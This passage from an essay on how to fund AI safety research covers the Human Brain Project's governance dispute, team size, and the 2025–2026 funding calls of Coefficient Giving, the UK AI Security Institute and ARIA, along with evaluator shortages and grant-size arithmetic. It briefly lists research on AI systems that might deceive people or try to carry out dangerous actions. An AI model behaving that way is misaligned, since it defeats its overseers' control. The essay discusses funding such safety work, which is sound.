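*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews the literature on whether funders should concentrate or spread their money. An article in Research Professional News, apparently by the same researchers, describes the results as "not clear-cut" and reports conceptual weaknesses in many of the studies. The evidence therefore gives funders some reason to doubt that bigger grants are more efficient, but it doesn't identify a best grant size.

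### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was far larger than any of the AI safety teams in the earlier cases, and its critics also complained that its aims were unclear. In 2013 the European Commission awarded about €1 billion to the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who wanted to build a computer simulation of the human brain. The project's *Foresight report on future neuroscience* (2015) describes it as a ten-year initiative. It involved hundreds of researchers, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015), and also aimed to improve understanding of the brain and develop new supercomputing methods.

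Progress on one of these aims might not help with another. Engineers could build a better supercomputer without learning how memory works, and a good experiment on memory might be useless to them. The project's three-person executive committee decided to cut cognitive and systems neuroscience, which study how the brain produces thought and behaviour. Critics thought this had turned a collaboration between disciplines into a computer science project, according to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*.

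In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter attacking the Human Brain Project's science and organisation. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It* (Theil, 2015) reports that the letter quickly gathered more than 800 signatures. The signatories threatened a boycott. Human Brain Project (2015), a set of slides for the project's funders, says that the board decided in October to begin mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, director of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany.

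All but two of the mediation committee's 27 scientists agreed with the critics on almost every point. In its report, the committee criticised the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, Markram in particular, and called on the directors to break the simulation into smaller parts, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (March 2015).

The board had already voted in February to disband the executive committee. Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* reports that a 22-member governing board took over its decisions. Markram called the recommendations "constructive" and thought they would strengthen the project.

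The Human Brain Project's scientific plan changed less than its management did. After the Commission signed a new contract with the project, one critic, Dayan, said that only a "comparatively minor-to-modest fraction" of the scientific recommendations had led to meaningful change. Science|Business' *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract* also quotes Marquardt, who declined to say whether the project should have adopted more of them, because he had been a mediator, not a reviewer.

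The protest followed a decision to narrow the project, so this was not simply a case of a huge team that lacked focus. The critics objected to what the leaders had cut and to how few people had made the choice. Some of them presumably also had a stake in the fields that were cut. The mediators asked for smaller parts so that the goals would be better specified, since progress towards a simulated brain is hard to check.

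The project's slides also describe a positive review by the Commission after the first year, which found that the project had met many of its expected goals. Yet hundreds of specialists thought the work was going in the wrong direction. It was apparently easier for the Commission to check whether the project was doing what it had promised than whether the promise made sense. But this dispute covers only the first two years of a ten-year programme, so it cannot settle whether the whole programme was worth its cost.

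### Teams of ten to thirty working on AI risk

A team of ten to thirty people is tiny compared with the Human Brain Project. Its members can talk to each other directly, and if the director makes a bad decision, the funder can deal with one person instead of a 22-member board. The Human Brain Project therefore gives little reason to worry about the size of such a team, though a small team can also have vague aims or leave too much to one person.

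Studies of disruption, however, measure team size by the number of authors on a paper, and they treat ten as large. A ten-person AI safety group therefore counts as a large team only if its members write together. The Future of Humanity Institute had about 40 staff at its largest, but Bostrom was the sole author of *Superintelligence*. Members of a broad group who follow separate interests will probably publish alone or in pairs, so the group will count as several small teams. A focused group that runs one safety test on thirty models might put every name on one paper and count as a large team. If small teams really are slightly more disruptive, that is a point in favour of the unfocused group.

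The research on returns to group size is closer to the foundation's choice, because Cook and colleagues counted people who worked under one leader. They made an exception for cheap junior staff, but every researcher in the invented example costs $100,000 a year, so their results favour the ten independent researchers. However, they measured papers and citations, not whether colleagues help each other abandon dead questions, which was the team's main advantage in the earlier calculation.

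Citations are also a poor measure of how much work reduces the risk from AI. A private report that persuades a company not to release a dangerous system may never be cited, while a popular test of language models could get thousands of citations without making a catastrophe any less likely. Disruption is not clearly the right aim either. Someone who runs an existing safety test on every new model is building on earlier work, and may prevent more harm than someone with a new theory. Even if a funder wants disruption, the index may take ten years or more to settle, which is too late for deciding whether to renew a three-year grant.

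Before making the grant, the foundation could ask which pieces of work the ten researchers expect to do together. If there are none, it has less reason to pay a team's overheads.

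## Specified calls for AI safety research in 2025 and 2026

A funder that distrusts vague proposals can write the questions itself and pay people to answer them. Open Philanthropy and two British government bodies have tried this for AI safety, with far more money than the Future of Life Institute had in 2015. Each specified something different in advance. Open Philanthropy listed subjects, the AI Security Institute asked for outputs with delivery dates, and the research agency ARIA designed a programme and looked for teams to build its parts.

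### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical research on AI safety. It said in its *Request for Proposals* that it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough.

The foundation listed 21 research areas, which broadly covered attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, studying how they might deceive people, examining their internal workings, and predicting their behaviour from theory. The staff marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three others: designing models that are easier to understand, thinking more clearly about the risks themselves, and finding entirely new ways to control AI far more capable than people. So applicants with the most open-ended ideas had to meet the highest standard, much as the critic of the Vitalik Buterin fellowship would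 have predicted.

However, the call restricted the subjects of research but set few other limits. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could pay for computing, a project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory, general support for an existing organisation, or the founding of a new one. A ten-person team with no definite plan could have applied for general support, as long as its subject was on the list.

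Applicants first submitted only 300 words, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. The applicants they liked then sent research plans and a budget. In the original version, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, the foundation hoped to decide within two months of the application. It later changed this to two months from the full proposal, perhaps because the first target had been hard to meet.

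Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a list or total of the grants from this call, so outsiders can't tell whether the favourite areas got most of the money, or how much went to definite projects. The foundation had described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was. Its late 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, mentions "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year. The technical team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* gives a final 2025 figure of over $150 million.

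That growth shows the team found much more to fund, but some of the money was general support for established organisations such as Redwood Research, which could have received it without a call.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on controlling advanced AI, in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About a fifth of this, £5.6 million, came from OpenAI, which builds advanced AI. Under the guidance for applicants, each funder can also score applications by its own criteria, although an expert panel assesses them too.

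UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad challenges: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Under these, it lists many questions by academic discipline, and applicants could also propose something not on the list.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked applicants for a definite plan, with up to 500 words on the problem and another 500 on "deliverables" and dates. Reviewers looked for clear objectives, a method and expected outcomes, but also for more than an incremental improvement on existing work. These criteria are hard to meet together, because incremental work usually has the most predictable results. AISI normally pays only after teams report on milestones, as it does with its Challenge Fund. When a project ends, AISI staff check whether the team has met all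 the agreed outcomes.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was about £450,000. The UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the announcement to February 20, 2026.

Shortlisted applicants had better than even odds of winning, and four weeks to improve their proposals with a "research sponsor", an adviser assigned by AISI who took no part in the final assessment. AISI made about 94 percent of its rejections earlier, based on the short form. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first-stage results, which would mean assessing more than 100 applications a day. AISI may have taken longer, since it had planned to tell applicants its final decisions by November 19 but announced the winners three months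 later.

The winners are pursuing different kinds of research. LawZero, a non-profit, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and limits on memory could shape what AI systems do. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that should make models easier to predict.

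Silverstein had already helped develop that method. This is a good reason to fund her, but as with the 2015 grants, it doesn't show how much of the work would have happened without the funding. The first-stage form had no question about that, though it had one about the applicant's five most relevant earlier outputs.

UK AISI said in February that applications for another funding round would open in the summer of 2026. A later version of AISI's *The Alignment Project* says, without explaining the change, that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. Anyone who spent the spring preparing for a second round now has to wait, whereas a team with five years of general support could have started work.

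### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) specified more than either of the others. *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme built around one technical idea. People write a mathematical model of some part of the world and a precise statement of what an AI system must not do there. The system then has to supply a proof that its plan is safe, and a separate program checks the proof. For example, an AI that managed an electricity grid might have to prove that its plan would never overload a line.

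ARIA divided its Safeguarded AI programme into parts and issued a separate call for most of them. It offered up to £3.5 million, across an expected 10 to 16 awards, for the first year of work on mathematical theory, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) lists another £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers. Six teams from fields such as law, economics and philosophy studied how the technology could fit society's values. Nine more worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The programme was large but focused, because all the teams worked on parts of one plan.

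ARIA planned the largest single award, £18 million for one team to do machine learning research and build the AI that would write the models and proofs, but never made the award. Under ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025), the team would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 and reported against requirements set in advance. Applications were due on October 1, 2025.

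As the deadline approached, the programme's leaders thought they would probably reject every applicant. ARIA (2025) explains that the last four or five leading AI models had improved so quickly that the agency expected many of the capabilities it wanted to appear soon anyway. Its chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the agency did, putting its effort into the software part of the programme instead. ARIA has since shifted the programme towards practical uses, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics, under Nora Ammann, who earlier co-founded PIBBSS.

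The cancellation supports specification. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes ARIA, under the programme's revised plan, as funding capabilities that are unlikely to exist without it. The agency had written down the machine learning team's purpose, so it could check whether that purpose still applied, and it saved £18 million when it decided that it did not. If ARIA had already given the money to a broad team, the decision would have fallen to people whose salaries depended on it.

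But the plan lasted less than two years. Almost a third of the programme's budget depended on a part that the agency dropped before work began, and by then some applicants had presumably written most of a bid. ARIA could also be wrong about what will appear by default. It could adapt to the news only because it had kept the freedom to change direction, which defenders of broad teams want researchers to have too.

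| | Open Philanthropy's call | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $40 million planned | £27 million | £59 million |
| Subject | 21 listed areas | Two broad challenges | One technical plan |
| Work | Varied with the type of grant | Agreed outputs and dates | Parts designed by the agency |
| Known awards | No published total | 60 projects | Includes six social and nine application teams |
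| Later change | Closed; staff hoped to reopen it | No similar round likely in 2026 | Largest award cancelled |

### Who knows which questions matter

Both organizations acknowledged that their research lists favored subjects their staff already knew. Open Philanthropy's staff called their list "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and denied that it contained the objectively most important subjects. UK AISI said that many of its questions concerned methods its own staff already studied, mainly ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It asked readers not to take the extra detail on these methods as a sign of importance.

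Applicants will probably take it as one anyway. A detailed entry shows what the funder understands, and it is easier to write a convincing proposal for reviewers who know the literature. If the staff have overlooked a problem, many people who could have worked on it will apply for something else. A specified call can make a whole field drift towards what interests a few evaluators, who are badly placed to notice, much as members of a broad team drift towards what interests their own disciplines.

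Both funders also accepted proposals outside their lists, which reduces the danger. But evaluators have little time, and unfamiliar ideas take longer to judge.

### The shortage of evaluators

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical team had only three grantmakers and expected to give away more than $130 million that year. According to its job advertisement, the team had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. With more staff, it hoped to update the 2025 call and perhaps keep it open permanently.

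Luke Muehlhauser, who leads another of the foundation's teams, made a stronger claim in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026). He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, but that very few people could find and check funding opportunities. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the foundation hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

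His team had begun to look for gaps in the field, decide what organisation would fill each one and recruit a founder. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications, so the team closed one of its calls for proposals to free up time. Coefficient Giving expects to open more calls on AI governance but has not decided when.

### Why scarce evaluators favour large grants

Such a shortage makes small projects harder to fund. Ozzie Gooen estimates that it takes ten hours to evaluate a $20,000 project and 60 to evaluate a $4 million one, so each hour of evaluation allows a funder to give out $2,000 in small grants or about $67,000 in large ones. At those rates, someone who spends 1,000 hours a year on evaluation can give away $2 million in small grants or about $67 million in large ones, and can reach Muehlhauser's $30 million only if nearly all of the money goes into large grants.

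Even if a dollar in small grants did five times as much good as a dollar in large ones, the evaluator should still choose the large ones, because $2 million × 5 = $10 million, far less than $67 million. Small grants would have to do about 33 times as much good per dollar to match the large ones.

This treats unspent money as worthless, which is too harsh, because the foundation can spend it next year. Suppose a saved dollar is worth 90 percent as much as a dollar in a large grant today. The large grants then add only 10 cents of value per dollar, or $6.7 million in a year. If m is how many times as much good a dollar does in small grants, the two are equal when

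2 × (m − 0.9) = 6.7

which gives m = 4.2 or so. Small grants now have to be about four times as good, rather than 33 times. A funder who thinks that money loses value quickly will favour large grants much more than one who is happy to wait. Coefficient Giving belongs to the first group. It argues in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

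The same problem arises in a hypothetical choice between one $3 million team and ten $300,000 projects. If the team takes 60 hours to assess and each project takes 20, the projects take 140 more hours in total. For an evaluator who awards $30 million in 1,000 hours, the extra time delays $4.2 million in grants, more than the projects cost. A foundation could prefer the broad team even if it thought the ten projects were somewhat better research. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post said that legal and administrative costs also rise with the number of grants, more or less regardless of their size.

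Coefficient Giving has moved towards large grants. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The same sum would pay for more than 500 projects of $300,000 each, too many for a small group of evaluators to select carefully.

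The foundation gives other reasons for these grants. It wants its strongest organisations to be more ambitious, and it gave more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which already had a record that staff could examine. It also says that it cares more about impact than about giving out more money, and that it still rejects good proposals. All of this may be true, but outsiders would see much the same thing if the foundation were choosing large grants mainly to save time.

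### Is the shortage real?

Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to make them sound important. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires experienced people for a month or two to give away millions of dollars. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient Giving should be able to use it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop using it.

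Muehlhauser answered that an organisation may have room for more money because it wants other funders, because the extra work would fall below the foundation's bar, or because nobody has had time to look at it again since its last grant. Only the last reason involves a shortage of staff, but it concerns organisations the foundation already knows, and giving them a quick top-up seems easier than recruiting founders.

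Alexander has run into the limit himself, though. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he reports that he funded 42 of 654 applications and that some great ideas went unfunded because the evaluators couldn't examine them deeply enough.

Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers. That is about 28 workers per grantmaker, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. He thought that if money was plentiful, perhaps some grantmakers should do research instead. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that his workforce estimate was probably too low and that the people who matter are those who would join the field if funded. The second point seems right in principle, but nobody knows how many such people there are.

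It also depends on whether grantmakers can create good organisations. Aaron Scher suspected that there was plenty of money but few strong applicants, and he wanted evidence that the foundation's new method worked before he accepted that the foundation needed more people. Muehlhauser had reported strong success without giving figures. In theory, the method could combine the advantages of freedom and specification, because the funder states an organisation's purpose and the founder chooses its projects. It also relies heavily on the funder's view of what the field lacks.

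Coefficient Giving had hoped to fill at least ten roles. More than 1,500 people applied, according to a rejection email from the foundation that a reader posted under the article. Muehlhauser said the foundation often hired fewer people than planned in a round because it would not lower its standards and its managers had little time.

A foundation in this position could investigate each grant less thoroughly, as one commenter suggested. Coefficient Giving has partly done this by shortening its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Simpler procedures therefore explain at least part of the jump in spending, which suggests that the shortage in May was partly a choice. It will take years to find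 out what the foundation has missed by checking less.

### Do the evaluators know how to evaluate?

One critic of AI safety funders, who had run a group that lobbied the US Congress, blamed inexperience. The critic looked up the staff of five large funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. Grantmakers elsewhere often publish a scoring sheet before they invite applications. A homelessness programme that the critic helped to run, for example, gave charities up to eight points for providing as many apartments as they had promised. The critic found no such formal scoring for most AI governance grants.

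The critic thought this informality led funders to overfund research. By the critic's count, US AI governance had about three researchers for each advocate, although many good policy ideas already had nobody to promote them. Grantmakers with a research background outnumbered those from advocacy by four to one, and they might feel more comfortable with research proposals.

This explanation is plausible, and it fits with what both Open Philanthropy and AISI admit, that their lists lean towards what their staff know. But it comes from someone who runs an advocacy group and so has an interest in the conclusion. A search of online profiles can also miss experience, and a ratio of three to one isn't wrong in itself. If the explanation is right, a more precise call would not help, because the same people would write it.

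Scoring sheets would help less in AI governance than in housing, where an evaluator can count apartments, because the critic concedes that AI governance offers very little feedback about what works. A funder could award eight points for published papers and learn nothing about risk. The more useful part of the proposal is that evaluators should write down what they value before they see the applications, and then explain any exceptions. AISI has partly done this by publishing five criteria (relevance, feasibility, novelty, usefulness and the quality of the team), but the guidance gives them no weights.

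Funders could also separate proposing a project from running it. Applicants usually have to find a gap in the field, design a project and show that they are the right people to run it. One policy institute in Washington pays up to $10,000 for a published project idea, even if its author doesn't want to carry it out, and then helps look for someone to lead it. This lets more people suggest research questions, though someone still has to choose among them.

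### Paying people for work that AI can do

ARIA cancelled its largest award because it expected AI systems to acquire the necessary abilities without that funding. The same reasoning could apply to many narrow grants. If a funder can describe a task precisely enough to check an applicant's work, it may soon be able to give the task to an AI system instead.

Some evidence suggests that AI can do a large part of such work, but not all of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please on a subject they have just spent months on. Still, the agents fell short even though somebody had already chosen the questions, which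 is supposed to be the hard part.

In the invented project on whether a model refuses dangerous requests in rare languages, the researcher might spend 70 percent of her three years writing code and running tests, and the other 30 percent deciding what to test and whether to believe the results. If AI cuts the coding and testing time by 90 percent, the project takes 37 percent of the original time, or about 13 months, and the salary cost falls from $300,000 to about $111,000. Judgement then takes up 81 percent of her time, up from 30 percent. If she also spends six months checking the code for mistakes, she still saves about 17 months, nearly half of the three years.

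AI lowers the value of paying someone three years' salary for a narrow task, but the task still has value. The funder might get the same answer for about half the price or less, and spend more on computing. Open Philanthropy's call already offered grants for computing alone, and hoped to approve some of them faster than others. Some narrow work will still need people, such as interviews with officials or tests that depend on native speakers of a rare language.

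This strengthens the case for paying people with good judgement more than the case for funding a broad team of beginners, because newcomers at the Future of Humanity Institute struggled most with choosing questions and recognising bad results. A supervisor who can use AI for the engineering may also want fewer junior researchers, which would weaken the argument that groups train people.

### Less time for open-ended work

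Coefficient Giving is in a hurry partly because it thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly, may arrive within a few years. If so, giving researchers unrestricted time looks less attractive, because the scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute outperformed their comparison group only after four or five years. Open Philanthropy conceded in its 2025 call that basic research often takes many years or even decades to produce useful techniques, but it thought there might still be enough time.

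The earlier example of a known and a new method can show how short the time would have to be. Exploring gave 2.90 successes over five periods and the known method 2.50, but in the first period alone the figures were 0.42 and 0.50. Let x be the chance that AI makes everything after the first period irrelevant. Exploring is better as long as

0.42x + 2.90(1 − x) > 0.50x + 2.50(1 − x)

which is true when x is below about 0.83. A funder could think it quite likely that time is very short and still pay for exploration, because the extra successes in the longer case outweigh a small loss in the shorter one.

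The margin is much smaller if free teams waste some of their time. If one in ten produces nothing, x has to be below about 0.47. A funder who is unsure about both the timeline and the team should probably ask for a definite project, or at least an early look at the work.

AI may also shorten the periods needed for exploration, provided that researchers can tell good results from bad ones. If agents can do the engineering for a new method in a month instead of a year, a researcher can try it, drop it and try another before the first annual report to the foundation is due.

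Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams make grants that suit a range of possible arrival dates. Its leadership thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI develops more slowly.
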